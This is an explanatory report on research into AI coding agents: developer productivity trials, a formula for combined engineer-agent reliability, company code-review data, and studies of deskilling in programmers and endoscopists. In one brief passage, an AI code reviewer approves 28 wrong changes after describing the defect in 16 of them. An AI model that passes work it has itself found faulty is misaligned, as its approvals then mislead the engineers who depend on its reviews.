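For the original trial, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The projects were mature and averaged more than a million lines of code. The developers listed 246 real tasks, averaging about two hours each, and a simulated coin flip determined whether they could use AI on each one. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

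The developers predicted that AI would shorten their tasks by 24%, but tasks took 19% longer with AI. Afterwards, they still believed that AI had shortened the tasks by 20%.

Becker and colleagues found possible reasons for the slowdown, some of which concern expertise directly. The slowdown was greater on tasks the developers knew well, and several developers reported that the AI lacked their unwritten knowledge of the projects. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code. The trial was too small to establish any one of these causes, and the researchers present them as suggestive.

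An expert can gain less from AI than a newcomer and still produce the better outcome with it, so the trial does not mean that expertise makes people worse at using AI. In an invented example, an expert does a task in one hour alone and 1.2 hours with an agent, while a newcomer needs five hours alone and two with the agent. The agent slows the expert by 20% and saves the newcomer 60% of the time, but the expert finishes first with or without it. METR measured how much AI changed an expert's speed, while Anthropic compared the results that people with different expertise got from the same tool.

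The 19% slowdown is now only of historical interest, because the models tested are long out of date. The estimate was also imprecise, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study*, a reanalysis that allowed for the variation usually found between medical and economic trials, put the probability of a slowdown at only 66% to 79%.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. Becker, Rush and colleagues published the results in February 2026 in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*.

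| Group | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Second trial, returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Second trial, new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both newer intervals are consistent with no effect, but METR thinks the true saving is probably larger than the estimates. Many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, even for $50 an hour, and some declined to take part. Between 30% and 50% of participants left out tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided any task that would take two hours with AI but twenty without it. The trial thus lost the people and tasks with the most to gain, and METR called its data very weak evidence about the size of the speedup. It also had trouble timing developers who started an unrelated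 task while the agent worked.

The average may also hide differences between tasks. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a blogger's reanalysis of the data, estimated a speedup of 6% overall but 12% on tasks that developers had predicted, before the coin flip, would be much shorter with AI. If that holds up, experienced developers have some ability to tell which tasks suit an agent, a useful skill that job titles and coding tests would not reveal.

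*Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, a pilot METR published on 30 November 2026, compared two AI models instead of comparing work with and without AI. Every participant had eight hours to speed up the same fine-tuning script, a program that gives an existing AI model further training, and was randomly assigned either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. Nobody had to work without AI, which removed the main reason developers had for refusing. However, the pilot measures what a better model adds, and putting a figure on expertise would require a separate comparison of more and less skilled people on the same task.

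### Practice with the tool and years on the job

There is little evidence that experience with AI tools improves results. Experienced Claude Code users interrupt it more often than beginners do, but interruption rates don't measure how the work turned out. In METR's original trial, developers who had used Cursor before slowed down about as much as those who hadn't, and there was no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use.

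METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and those with more experience of AI tools reported larger gains. The typical respondent reported working three times as fast, but put the increase in the value of the work at between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the question. The gap may arise because people use AI for less useful jobs that they would otherwise have skipped, such as building a dashboard that few people need. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew how much the developers in the first trial had overestimated theirs.

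Employees at Anthropic who used its most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported that METR, which spent 11 weeks examining the company, considered these estimates very weak evidence because employees put little effort into them and one person's gain doesn't speed up a whole company by the same amount.

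The evidence on years of experience is also self-reported. SlashData found that 62% of developers with at least 16 years' experience reported spending less time on repetitive work because of AI tools, compared with 42% of those with two years or less. Among the least experienced, 44% said such work had increased. According to ITmedia's *「AIが得意なのはベテラン開発者の時短だった」* (2026), SlashData's explanation is that AI shortens the search for information when a developer already knows what to look for.

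That conflicts with much of the earlier research on AI assistance, in which, according to Becker and colleagues, less experienced workers gained most. Many of those experiments used small, self-contained tasks, such as writing a basic web server to pass a given set of tests, and the instructions contained nearly everything the worker needed to know. Instructions for work on an unfamiliar company's payment system would leave more out, and an experienced developer has a better idea of what is missing.

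Outside software, researchers have barely begun to measure how much an engineer's expertise improves the outcome of AI-assisted work. The closest large study, *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), analysed over half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists, some of them in engineering, sent to ChatGPT. The scientists followed up on about a third of their requests, for example to have the output checked or revised. Within the same kind of task, they did so more often when the request called for more scientific expertise. Experts evidently correct the AI more on demanding work, but nobody has yet measured how much this improves the science.

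## How reliable an engineer and an AI agent are together

An engineer's expertise matters to an employer mainly because it improves the finished work, so the relevant measure is how often a change is correct after an agent has written it and an engineer has checked it. Four probabilities determine that rate.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| p | Chance that the agent's work is right when it hands the work over |
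| d | Chance that the engineer catches the error when the work is wrong |
| r | Chance that the repair succeeds once the engineer has caught an error |
| f | Chance that the engineer spoils work that was right |

A change can end up right by two routes. Either the agent gets it right and the engineer leaves it intact, with probability p(1 − f), or the agent gets it wrong, the engineer catches the error and the repair succeeds, with probability (1 − p)dr. Adding the two gives:

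Final reliability = p(1 − f) + (1 − p)dr

### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that p = 0.90, d = 0.8, r = 0.9 and f = 0.02. Out of 1,000 changes, the agent gets 900 right, and the engineer spoils 18 of those, perhaps by insisting on an unnecessary fix, leaving 882 right. Of the 100 wrong changes, the engineer catches 80 and repairs 72. In total, 954 changes are right, a reliability of 95.4%.

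The company then switches to a better AI model that gets 97% of changes right. The number of changes also doubles, so the engineer has twice as much to read. Because of this, and because the engineer now seldom finds anything wrong, the engineer catches only 40% of the errors.

| | Older AI model, attentive engineer | Better AI model, less attentive engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's work right (p) | 90% | 97% |
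| Errors caught (d) | 80% | 40% |
| Final reliability | 95.4% | 96.1% |
| Share of the agent's errors that escape | 28% | 64% |
| Changes made | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Faulty changes | about 46 | about 77 |

Reliability rose slightly even though the engineer became half as good at catching errors. An error escapes if the engineer misses it or fails to repair it, so the share that escapes is 1 − dr, where d is the share of errors caught and r is the share of those repaired. The share that escapes more than doubled. A manager who watched only overall reliability would see an improvement while customers ran into more faults than before.

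The source of the faults also changes with the model. With the older model, 28 of the 46 faulty changes come from the agent's errors and 18 from the engineer's own mistakes, while with the better model the two are about equal, at 38 and 39. An engineer improves on the agent's unaided reliability only if (1 − p)dr is greater than pf. With the better model it isn't (1.1% against 1.9%), and the agent alone would have been more reliable, at 97%. Bringing d back up to 0.8 would raise their combined reliability to 97.2%, while cutting f from 2% to 0.5% would raise it to 97.6%, so the engineer's mistaken corrections matter more as agents improve.

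That comparison treats every fault as equally bad. An engineer who clumsily rewords ten error messages but prevents one double charge has probably done more good than harm, so it makes sense to apply the formula to serious errors separately.

The measured value of p also depends on when someone measures it. *Between the Commits* (2026) examined the session transcripts of a small codebase written entirely by AI. In 15 of 105 cases (14.3%), the agent introduced an error and corrected it before committing the code. Those errors never reached a reviewer, so they don't count against p here, and a study of commit histories would miss them.

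Nobody has measured all four quantities for the same engineers and the same work. The value of r above may be too high, since in Anthropic's Claude Code data even experts reached at least partial success in only about 80% of the sessions that hit trouble. There is more evidence for d and f.

### Errors that neither of them sees

The formula overestimates the pair's reliability because it uses the same d for every error. Some errors are much easier to notice than others, and those that are hard for the agent to avoid are often hard for the engineer to notice too. For example, a wrong diagnosis that fits the visible evidence can mislead both of them.

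For example, suppose (again with invented numbers) that an agent makes 10,000 changes and gets 1,000 wrong, with 800 obvious errors and 200 subtle ones. The engineer catches 95% of the obvious errors and 20% of the subtle ones, or 800 in all, so d is 80%. A better AI model then eliminates 700 of the obvious errors and none of the subtle ones. The engineer works just as carefully and now catches 95 of the 100 obvious errors and 40 of the 200 subtle ones. That is 135 out of 300, so d has fallen to 45%. A low d therefore doesn't necessarily mean the engineer has become lazy or unskilled.

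The best measurement of how far human and AI blind spots overlap comes from code review. For *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), Yang, He and colleagues searched the histories of 98 open-source projects for bugs that people had confirmed and fixed. They traced each bug to the pull request that introduced it (a proposed set of changes that colleagues can review before merging it into the main code). Of the 1,000 bugs they used, human reviewers had caught half before the merge, and people had discovered the other half only afterwards. The researchers then had AI agents review the original pull requests without telling the agents that a bug existed.

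The best agent, running Claude Opus 5, found 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught and 64.2% of those they had missed, so it was more likely to miss a bug that the reviewers had also missed. The agent found 71.9% of all the bugs, and the agent and reviewers together found 82.1%. If their misses had been independent, the combined figure would have been about 86%.

The real overlap is probably larger, because the benchmark can't include bugs that nobody found. The result also bears only indirectly on an engineer checking an agent's work, because the agents here reviewed code rather than writing it, and most of that code dates from before agents wrote much.

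The same project histories give a rough value for d. While collecting bugs, Yang and colleagues came across roughly equal numbers of bugs that reviewers had caught before merging and bugs that people found later. Human review therefore caught about half of the bugs that were ever found. With d at 0.5 and the other numbers as in the older-model column, final reliability would be 92.7% instead of 95.4%.

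The agents were worse at finding bugs in large changes, and in pull requests that were themselves bug fixes, perhaps because checking whether a fix works draws attention away from whatever else it might break. They did much better when the fault was visible in the changed lines. The fix to the shop's "Pay" button would have been hard for them on two of these counts, since it was a bug fix and nothing in the edited page pointed to the server's repeat attempts. On 800 further tasks from two large private codebases, performance fell by as much as 25.5%. Only 22.8% of those bugs were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46.1% in the open-source projects, and more of them required knowledge of the project.

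Still, people and agents differed enough to be worth combining: human reviewers were better at spotting code that would be hard to maintain, and the agents were better at finding severe bugs and reliability problems. But the 82.1% is an optimistic estimate of what the combination would achieve, because it adds the agent's findings to those of people who reviewed without its help. Yang and colleagues cite an earlier controlled study in which expert developers read AI-written reviews before reviewing the code themselves. The AI reviews drew their attention to particular places, and the developers found more of the minor issues but not of the serious ones, and saved no time.

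In the formula, a reviewer catches an error only by both noticing it and acting on it. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) tested AI reviewers on plausible but wrong code. In one setting, Claude Haiku accepted 28 wrong changes, and it had described the defect in 16 of those reviews. It may have judged that the request didn't require the missing behaviour. A human reviewer who writes "might this fail if the reply is slow?" and then approves the change has also failed to catch the error.

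### How closely engineers check

In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 69% of developers agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with agent-generated code. Just over half found it difficult to spot problems in plausible-looking code, and 55% had trouble reviewing large changes or changes spread over many files. These are opinions and don't measure how many errors reviewers missed, but they describe the conditions in which one would expect d to fall.

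The survey also compared how people review code with how they approve an agent's actions. Of the 105 respondents who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Among the other respondents the figure was 67%, and the difference could be due to chance. The share who often approved actions without close review was highest for using the internet and other outside services (36%) and lowest for reading passwords and other sensitive files (21%). Developers who gave agents more freedom tended to review their requests less closely.

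Careless approval has little effect on d, since an engineer can allow every step and still read the result carefully. But the formula leaves out the harm an approved command can do even if the final code is perfect, such as deleting customer data. Knowing about the risk didn't seem to make people more careful. Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how much and how long people had used agents. One possible reason is that people who work on riskier systems both hear of more incidents and face more approval requests.

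The interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues give a closer view of what developers do when they can't read everything. The researchers describe four shortcuts.

Several developers checked the agent's plan and assumed the agent had followed it. One said that what the agent did in between didn't matter as long as the plan and the end result looked right.

**Treating passed tests as proof.** Reading test results takes less time than reading code, and one developer argued that nobody would need to read the code if the tests fully captured what the product manager wanted. That is true, but such tests are hard to write. In the online shop, a complete set would have included a slow reply from the payment company, and anyone who thought to test for that would already have been close to the right diagnosis.

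**Skimming.** Developers glanced over the names of new functions, the agent's explanations and its summary of the changes, looking for anything odd.

Developers sometimes trust an agent's work in areas they don't know well. One shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after reading every line and deciding the code "looked legit". Another gave the same prompt to two agents and felt more confident when the answers matched.

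The first three shortcuts all depend on material the agent produced. A wrong diagnosis usually carries over into all of it, as it did into the shop's tests, so an engineer who relies on that material is more likely to catch a slip, such as a forgotten step, than the wrong diagnosis. Agreement between two agents is better evidence, but weaker than agreement between two independent people, because the agents may have learned from much the same text. Tests can also be faulty. Of the 15 errors in *Between the Commits*, eight were in the tests and four in the code they tested. Those eight were found because the tests failed when they should have passed, which would not reveal a test that passes when it should fail.

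The shortcuts are more common in some settings than others. A developer working on a system that colleagues depended on read and approved every line, because people in meetings expected the developer to know exactly how the code worked. Another was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a demonstration. In Wu and colleagues' survey, only 38% said they relied on automated tests to review agents' code, and 63% said they compared it with the requirements. As with live monitoring, people may report more careful habits in a questionnaire than in an interview.

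*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports how often people review code in the open-source projects of 224 organisations, many of them AI developers. At least one person other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of the pull requests with no sign of AI use. For pull requests with traceable AI use, the rate was typically about eight percentage points lower. Weighting the analysis by contributor removed the gap, which suggests that a few very prolific people account for it.

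### When the engineer is the one who is wrong

An engineer can also overrule an agent that was right. If the online shop's customers really had been double-clicking, the engineer's message about the server's repeat attempts would have made the agent throw away a working fix. The payment records could identify the cause, since duplicates about five seconds apart would point to the server and duplicates a fraction of a second apart would point to the button. An engineer who checked them first would have a lower f than one who relied on a hunch.

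Researchers have rarely tried to measure f in engineering. The most striking evidence that skilled people reject correct answers comes from physics. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished research calculations from specialists, each with an answer that a computer could check. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. GPT-6 Astra, working alone in OpenAI's Codex, solved 49 of them.

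The researchers at first believed Astra had made errors on several more problems. When they checked with the specialists who had set those problems, they found subtle mistakes in the specialists' own solutions. After the specialists corrected them, Astra's answer turned out to be right in every case. A supervisor who trusted the original solutions would have replaced Astra's correct answers with wrong ones, even on problems in the supervisor's own specialty. Chandra and colleagues avoided this because they treated a disagreement as a reason to check both sides.

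*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports the same problem on a larger scale. Experts re-examined 230 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of specialist knowledge. The original marking had rejected the AI's answer to 98 of them. The experts traced 86 of these rejections to errors in the benchmark, four to the grading, and eight to mistakes by the AI.

These figures can't stand in for f, because an answer key differs from an engineer reviewing a change to their own system, who has the code, the logs and colleagues to consult and often knows things that the agent doesn't. But the physics results do illustrate how most corrections can become unnecessary when an agent is very accurate. In the worked example with the older AI model, the engineer intervenes in 98 of every 1,000 changes, of which 80 were wrong and 18 were right. With the better model and the less attentive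 engineer, there are about 31 interventions, and roughly 19 of them are on work that was right. The engineer is no more likely than before to correct work that was right, but most corrections are now unnecessary because so little of the work is wrong.

It can also be hard to tell whether work was correct. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* examined 27 cases in which an AI reviewer rejected a change that the benchmark counted as correct. In 24 of them the reviewer had pointed to a real defect, and in 18 of those 24 the official fix, which served as the standard of correctness, contained the same defect. Mistakes in the official fixes will therefore carry over into any estimate of p or f based on them.

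### What companies' records show

If engineers are catching fewer errors as agents write more, faults should be turning up in live software. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of a single company so far. It covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized software firm from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the firm's head of technology told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer.

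Developers started using AI at different times, so He and colleagues compared the change in each person's output after they started with the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. This removes fixed differences between people and anything that affected the whole firm, although developers chose when to start and how heavily to use the tools. The researchers' preferred estimate is that AI use at the level the firm had reached by April 2026 increased the number of pull requests by 46%. The raw increase was larger because it includes firm-wide trends.

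| At the firm | From | To |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Pull requests that at least one person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests on which a human reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests that an AI tool reviewed | 19% | 84% |

The number of reviewers grew only half as fast as needed to keep each person's load the same, and the load roughly doubled. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month while approving twice as many without comment.

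Yet the share of pull requests that were reverts, meaning changes that undo an earlier one, fell slightly. Agents may have become more accurate, with AI reviewers making up for the people who were no longer looking. Or reverts may be a poor measure of faults, because developers mostly revert a change when it breaks something quickly and obviously. Nobody would have reverted the "Pay" button fix two weeks later, because it did no harm; they would have written a second fix.

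At April 2026 levels of use, bug-fix pull requests per developer rose to 2.6 times their earlier number, while all pull requests rose to 1.8 times. He and colleagues can't tell whether the additional fixes repaired old defects or new ones. In one check, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after merging AI-written code, but the researchers could match the later pull requests to that code only by project, not by file. They conclude that quality did not drop suddenly, but caution that reverts miss defects, incidents and code that will be hard to maintain. Even a steady share of reverts means more reverts in total when output grows, and reverts per developer rose to 1.4 times the earlier level.

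Google researchers Tran, Lewis and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern on a much larger scale in *Characterizing the Quality Profile of AI-Generated C++ in Production*. They tracked 3.52 million code changes at a large technology company from April 2025 to April 2026, using software that recorded, as people worked, which parts AI had generated. AI-generated C++ changes failed to build about 1.3 times as often as human-written ones and drew 1.92 times as many objections that the author had to resolve before submitting the code. Once in use, however, they were reverted about 0.9 times as often.

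The agent's p in the formula was lower than a human author's, and checking made up the difference. The comparison doesn't adjust for the size of changes, and AI-generated ones were much larger (a median of 89 lines against 33), which alone would attract more objections. Some faults also got through because they broke nothing. Code that wastes memory, for example, still passes its tests, and no one reverts it. Over the year, processing power use grew by about 31% for mostly AI-written functions and 25% for mostly human-written ones, while memory use grew by 36% and 25%, respectively.

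The worked example also assumed that twice as many changes means twice as much software reaching users. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) tested this in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, using data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people used AI. Adopting all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, raised commits by 180% and projects per developer by 50%. It raised releases, the packaged versions that users install, by only 30%.

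They explain the gap by human work, such as reviewing, that AI hasn't sped up, and they estimate how poorly extra code can substitute for it. Their estimate is an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, where zero would mean that the two are useful only in fixed proportions, like taxis and drivers. In a simplified version with a single stage and equal weights:

Output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × human effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

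If code and human effort both start at 1, and code rises to 2.8 while human effort stays the same, output rises by about 24%. With unlimited code, it would rise by only 26%. Demirer and colleagues' own calculation has several such stages in a row.

So the number of faulty changes that reach users may have grown more slowly than the amount of code. But if commits rose to 2.8 times their earlier level and releases to only 1.3 times, the average release now contains more than twice as many commits, which gives reviewers more places to overlook something. Demirer and colleagues can't say whether quality suffered, because they could judge it only indirectly, from app store ratings and downloads, and their data exclude software that companies build for internal use.

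None of these three studies counts production incidents, the failures that users notice. Counting them would require tracing each incident to the change that caused it, then checking whether AI wrote that change and whether anyone read it before it went live. Yang and colleagues did the tracing part for ordinary bugs in public projects, so the method exists. A company still needs to apply it to its own incidents and publish the results.

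## Loss of engineering skill and what counters it

Engineers miss more of an agent's errors when they are tired or overloaded. They may also catch fewer over the years if working with agents leaves them less able to spot a wrong diagnosis. People who warn about this decline tend to confuse three different problems and cite evidence for one as if it supported the others.

Skill loss is the decline of an ability through lack of practice. Missed skill formation is the failure to acquire an ability because AI did the work people would have learned it from. An engineer can also keep every general skill and still lose track of a particular system because an agent has been changing it.

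Suppose another cluster of double charges appears in the online shop two years after the first. The engineer who solved the original case has handed every complaint to an agent since then and, through skill loss, no longer thinks to check what time the complaints came in. A colleague who joined last year has never diagnosed a payment fault unaided and doesn't know that a slow reply can cause a duplicate, which is missed skill formation. A third engineer is still skilled but searches the records for duplicates five seconds apart, because nobody on the team noticed that an agent shortened the server's waiting time to two seconds in the spring.

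| Problem | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|
| Skill loss | Experienced people do worse without AI after a period of using it than they did before, while similar people who never used it don't decline |
| Missed skill formation | Learners who had AI, by random assignment, do worse without it than learners who had none, preferably months later |
| Lost knowledge of a system | Engineers can explain and repair the parts of their own system that people wrote better than comparable parts that agents wrote |

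The last of these is probably the quickest to fix, since a capable engineer can relearn a system from its code and records, perhaps in days, while someone who never learned to debug may need months or years. A general skills test wouldn't reveal this lack of system knowledge, because the engineer would pass it.

### Learning a new library with and without AI

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) directly tested whether using AI keeps developers from forming new skills. The researchers recruited 52 developers who used Python at least once a week, had tried AI coding assistants, and had never used Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once, such as waiting for many network replies. Anthropic, whose fellowship programme supported the work, describes the participants as mostly junior, though 29 reported seven or more years of coding experience.

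Participants had up to 35 minutes for two tasks. They wrote a timer that printed each passing second while other functions ran, then a function that fetched records and handled missing ones. Everyone had instructions and web search. Half, chosen at random, also had a chat assistant based on GPT-4o that could see their code and would write the complete answer if asked. Shen and Tamkin told everyone to work as fast as possible, and everyone knew that a quiz would follow.

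The quiz had 14 questions on concepts, reading code and debugging, and participants could not use AI. Those who had coded with AI averaged 50%, and those who had coded by hand averaged 67%. The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. If the scores in both groups followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen person who had coded by hand would outscore a randomly chosen AI user about seven times in ten.

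The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Four people without AI ran out of time on the second task, while everyone with AI completed it. That should have helped the AI group on the quiz, since its members saw all the material.

The gap was widest on debugging questions and narrowest on code reading. Shen and Tamkin had not planned this breakdown, so it is weaker evidence than the overall result, but it fits the screen recordings, in which the typical participant without AI ran into three errors and the typical AI user into one. Participants could learn some of the quiz material by fixing these errors. For example, a Trio function does nothing when a program only calls it; the program also has to "await" it. If the programmer forgets, Python warns that the function never ran, and the programmer has to work out what awaiting means before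 the program will behave. The assistant's code rarely triggered this warning, so an AI user could finish without learning about awaiting.

That matters for redirection because an engineer who corrects an agent's diagnosis is debugging. Shen and Tamkin left code-writing questions out of the quiz, partly because they expect that remembering the exact form of a command will matter less as AI writes more code.

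### Six ways of using the assistant

Averages hide how differently people worked. Shen and Tamkin watched the recordings and sorted 24 of the 26 AI users into six groups.

| How participants used the AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to check their own understanding | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation of the code together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
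| Asked only about concepts, wrote the code and fixed the errors themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Started with a question or two, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Kept asking it to find errors or check the code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The twelve people in the first three rows averaged about 69%, much the same as people who had no AI. The other twelve averaged about 33%, so the whole deficit came from half of the AI users. The people who kept sending the assistant their errors had the worst results in both speed and learning. They worked roughly like an engineer who tells an agent "it's still broken" and leaves the diagnosis to it.

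Typing out the AI's code by hand didn't seem to help. People who retyped it scored about the same as people who pasted it, and took longer. Scores were higher among people who put effort into understanding.

These groups are tiny, and results from two people are weak evidence. The participants also chose how they worked. Curious developers ask follow-up questions, and they would probably learn more with any tool, or none. Anthropic therefore does not claim that the patterns caused the scores.

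The main result is more reliable because AI access was randomly assigned, but it covers a narrow situation. Participants took the quiz minutes after the tasks, so the study didn't measure whether the gap would last through a month of daily work with Trio. They earned a flat $150 and had no job that required the library. The assistant was a chat window, and a current agent would have done both tasks with far less involvement from the person. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to harm learning more for that reason, which is plausible, but they didn't test it. Nobody in the trial had used Trio before, so it didn't test whether people lose skills they already have.

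### Logic puzzles and who asks for help

In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) measured a simpler skill before and after people had help. (This is not the Wu team that surveyed developers about agents.) The 124 participants in the skill study put six objects in order using five clues, first alone for about eight minutes, then in a 20-minute practice period, then alone again. During practice, 82 participants could press a button that revealed one object's place, at a small cost in points and therefore in pay. The button stood in for an AI assistant and was never wrong.

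In the final stage, people who had used the button placed 3.42 objects correctly per minute, compared with 3.86 for people who hadn't. The help may not have caused this difference, because participants chose whether to press the button. Someone who finds the puzzles hard has more reason to press it and would have been slower at the end anyway. The comparison group also included 33 people who had the button and never pressed it, perhaps because they were doing well.

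A fairer comparison is between the groups that Wu, Belem and colleagues assigned at random. One group had no help button, one lost 0.1 points for each press of the button, and one lost 0.18 points, where a solved puzzle earned one point. At the end the three groups were equally accurate, but the 0.1-point group took 112 seconds per puzzle, about a fifth longer than the 92 seconds taken by the group without help. The 0.18-point group took 87 seconds, so help with the larger deduction did no measurable harm.

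Even this finding needs some caution. The researchers dropped 26 of the 150 people they had recruited, eight of them because their account of their AI use didn't match the logs, which was more likely to happen with people who had the button. The easy-help group's shortfall was only marginally significant when the researchers measured improvement from start to finish in speed and accuracy combined. Every group improved on average, so the people with easy help learned less than they might have but didn't lose skill they already had.

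The researchers also modelled what went with improvement:

Change in ability = 0.668 − 0.531 × starting ability + 0.125 × share of practice time spent working alone

Starting ability and time alone are both measured relative to the average participant. People gained more if they started out weaker or spent longer on a puzzle before asking for help. One extra minute alone, out of the 20, was associated with answers about 2.5% faster and 1.5% more accurate. The number of requests made no difference once the model adjusted for starting ability. The estimate for time alone, 0.125, is uncertain (the interval runs from 0.002 to 0.246). Participants also chose how long to think before asking, so the estimate has the same self-selection problem as the comparison of people who did and didn't press the button.

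### Colonoscopy and experienced doctors

The main field evidence for skill loss in experienced professionals comes from medicine. During a colonoscopy, a doctor moves a camera through the large bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Detection software marks suspicious spots on the screen. According to The Hospitalist, four Polish centres introduced such software at the end of 2021 and then chose at random which examinations would use it. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations done without the software in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

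The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the 19 doctors, all experienced, found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations before (28.4%) and in 145 of 648 after (22.4%). The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for other factors. If it reflects a real decline in skill, the doctors missed an adenoma in about one in 17 of the later patients that they would have found a few months earlier.

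One possible mechanism is a change in where doctors look. An earlier study found that doctors' eyes travel a shorter distance across the screen when the software is on. Two gastroenterologists suggested in a letter to the journal that doctors wait for a marker to appear instead of searching systematically.

Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) collect the objections in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*. The patients before and after differed in ways that affect how likely they were to have an adenoma. The study didn't report how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, and doctors who hurry find less even if they haven't lost any skill. Two other measures, the number of adenomas per examination and the detection of advanced growths, didn't fall significantly. Margondai and colleagues think this is difficult to reconcile with a real loss of skill, although advanced growths are uncommon enough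 that a study of this size could easily miss a change.

The study also had no group of doctors who carried on without the software, so a seasonal change or a change in which patients came for examination could explain the fall. Budzyń and colleagues were surprised that the drop was larger in centres that had started with higher detection rates. Chance alone tends to produce that pattern, because a centre that has had an unusually good three months will usually do worse in the next three.

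In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) accept that the fall happened but call it "skill reallocation". A doctor who trusts the software to watch for growths may pay more attention to exposing the whole bowel wall or to judging which growths matter. They consider this harmless until the software fails or misleads and nobody has kept up the older skill. Budzyń and two co-authors replied to this and other letters, calling their own study hypothesis-generating and asking for rigorous trials.

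A later trial with a different design found no loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without the software, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted the examinations in which doctors found at least one growth of five millimetres or more. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study.

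| Doctors | Before the software | With the software | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The small changes among experienced doctors could all be due to chance, and three of the six went up while three went down. But the trial can't rule out a loss, because its estimate for these doctors is compatible with anything from a fall of about five percentage points to a rise of about two, compared with the Polish fall of six.

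Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using the software in some examinations during the weeks when the researchers measured them without it, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Skill might therefore decline while people rely on a tool and recover after they stop. Or the Norwegian doctors may never have relied on the software, since the experienced ones found no more growths with it than without it.

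The less experienced doctors did better with the software. After its removal they still found growths in a larger share of examinations than at the start, but the difference almost disappeared in a model that adjusted for which doctor did each examination. The trainees had about 17 months of practice between the first and last stages, and might have improved in that time without the software. The trial had no group that trained unaided, so it can't show whether the software hindered learning.

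A Japanese study of 53 doctors over three years also found no decline. According to the *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), doctors who already found many adenomas kept improving in examinations without the software, and doctors who found few didn't change significantly. So far, there is little evidence of a lasting loss of skill among experienced doctors, and the evidence for a temporary loss comes from a single before-and-after comparison.

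Engineers can take only a limited lesson from this, because finding a growth on a screen relies mostly on looking, while finding the cause of a double charge relies mostly on reasoning, and the two skills may fade at different speeds. One advantage of studying skill loss in medicine is that every examination yields a result researchers can count.

### What experienced engineers report

Software engineering has no equivalent of the colonoscopy studies. Margondai and colleagues found in 2026 that the evidence for skill loss among software engineers consisted of industry data on code and self-reports, neither of which could establish cause. A study like the colonoscopy ones would be hard to run because developers would have to work without AI, and METR had trouble finding developers willing to do that for even half their tasks.

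The most detailed self-reports come from Mali, Leinonen and Edwards (2026), in *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience*. Between June and September 2026, they asked 48 programmers, 33 of them software engineers, to rate 26 statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), once for programming with AI and once for programming without it.

| Statement (shortened) | Without AI | With AI |
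|---|---|---|
| I search documentation or forums | 4.19 | 2.46 |
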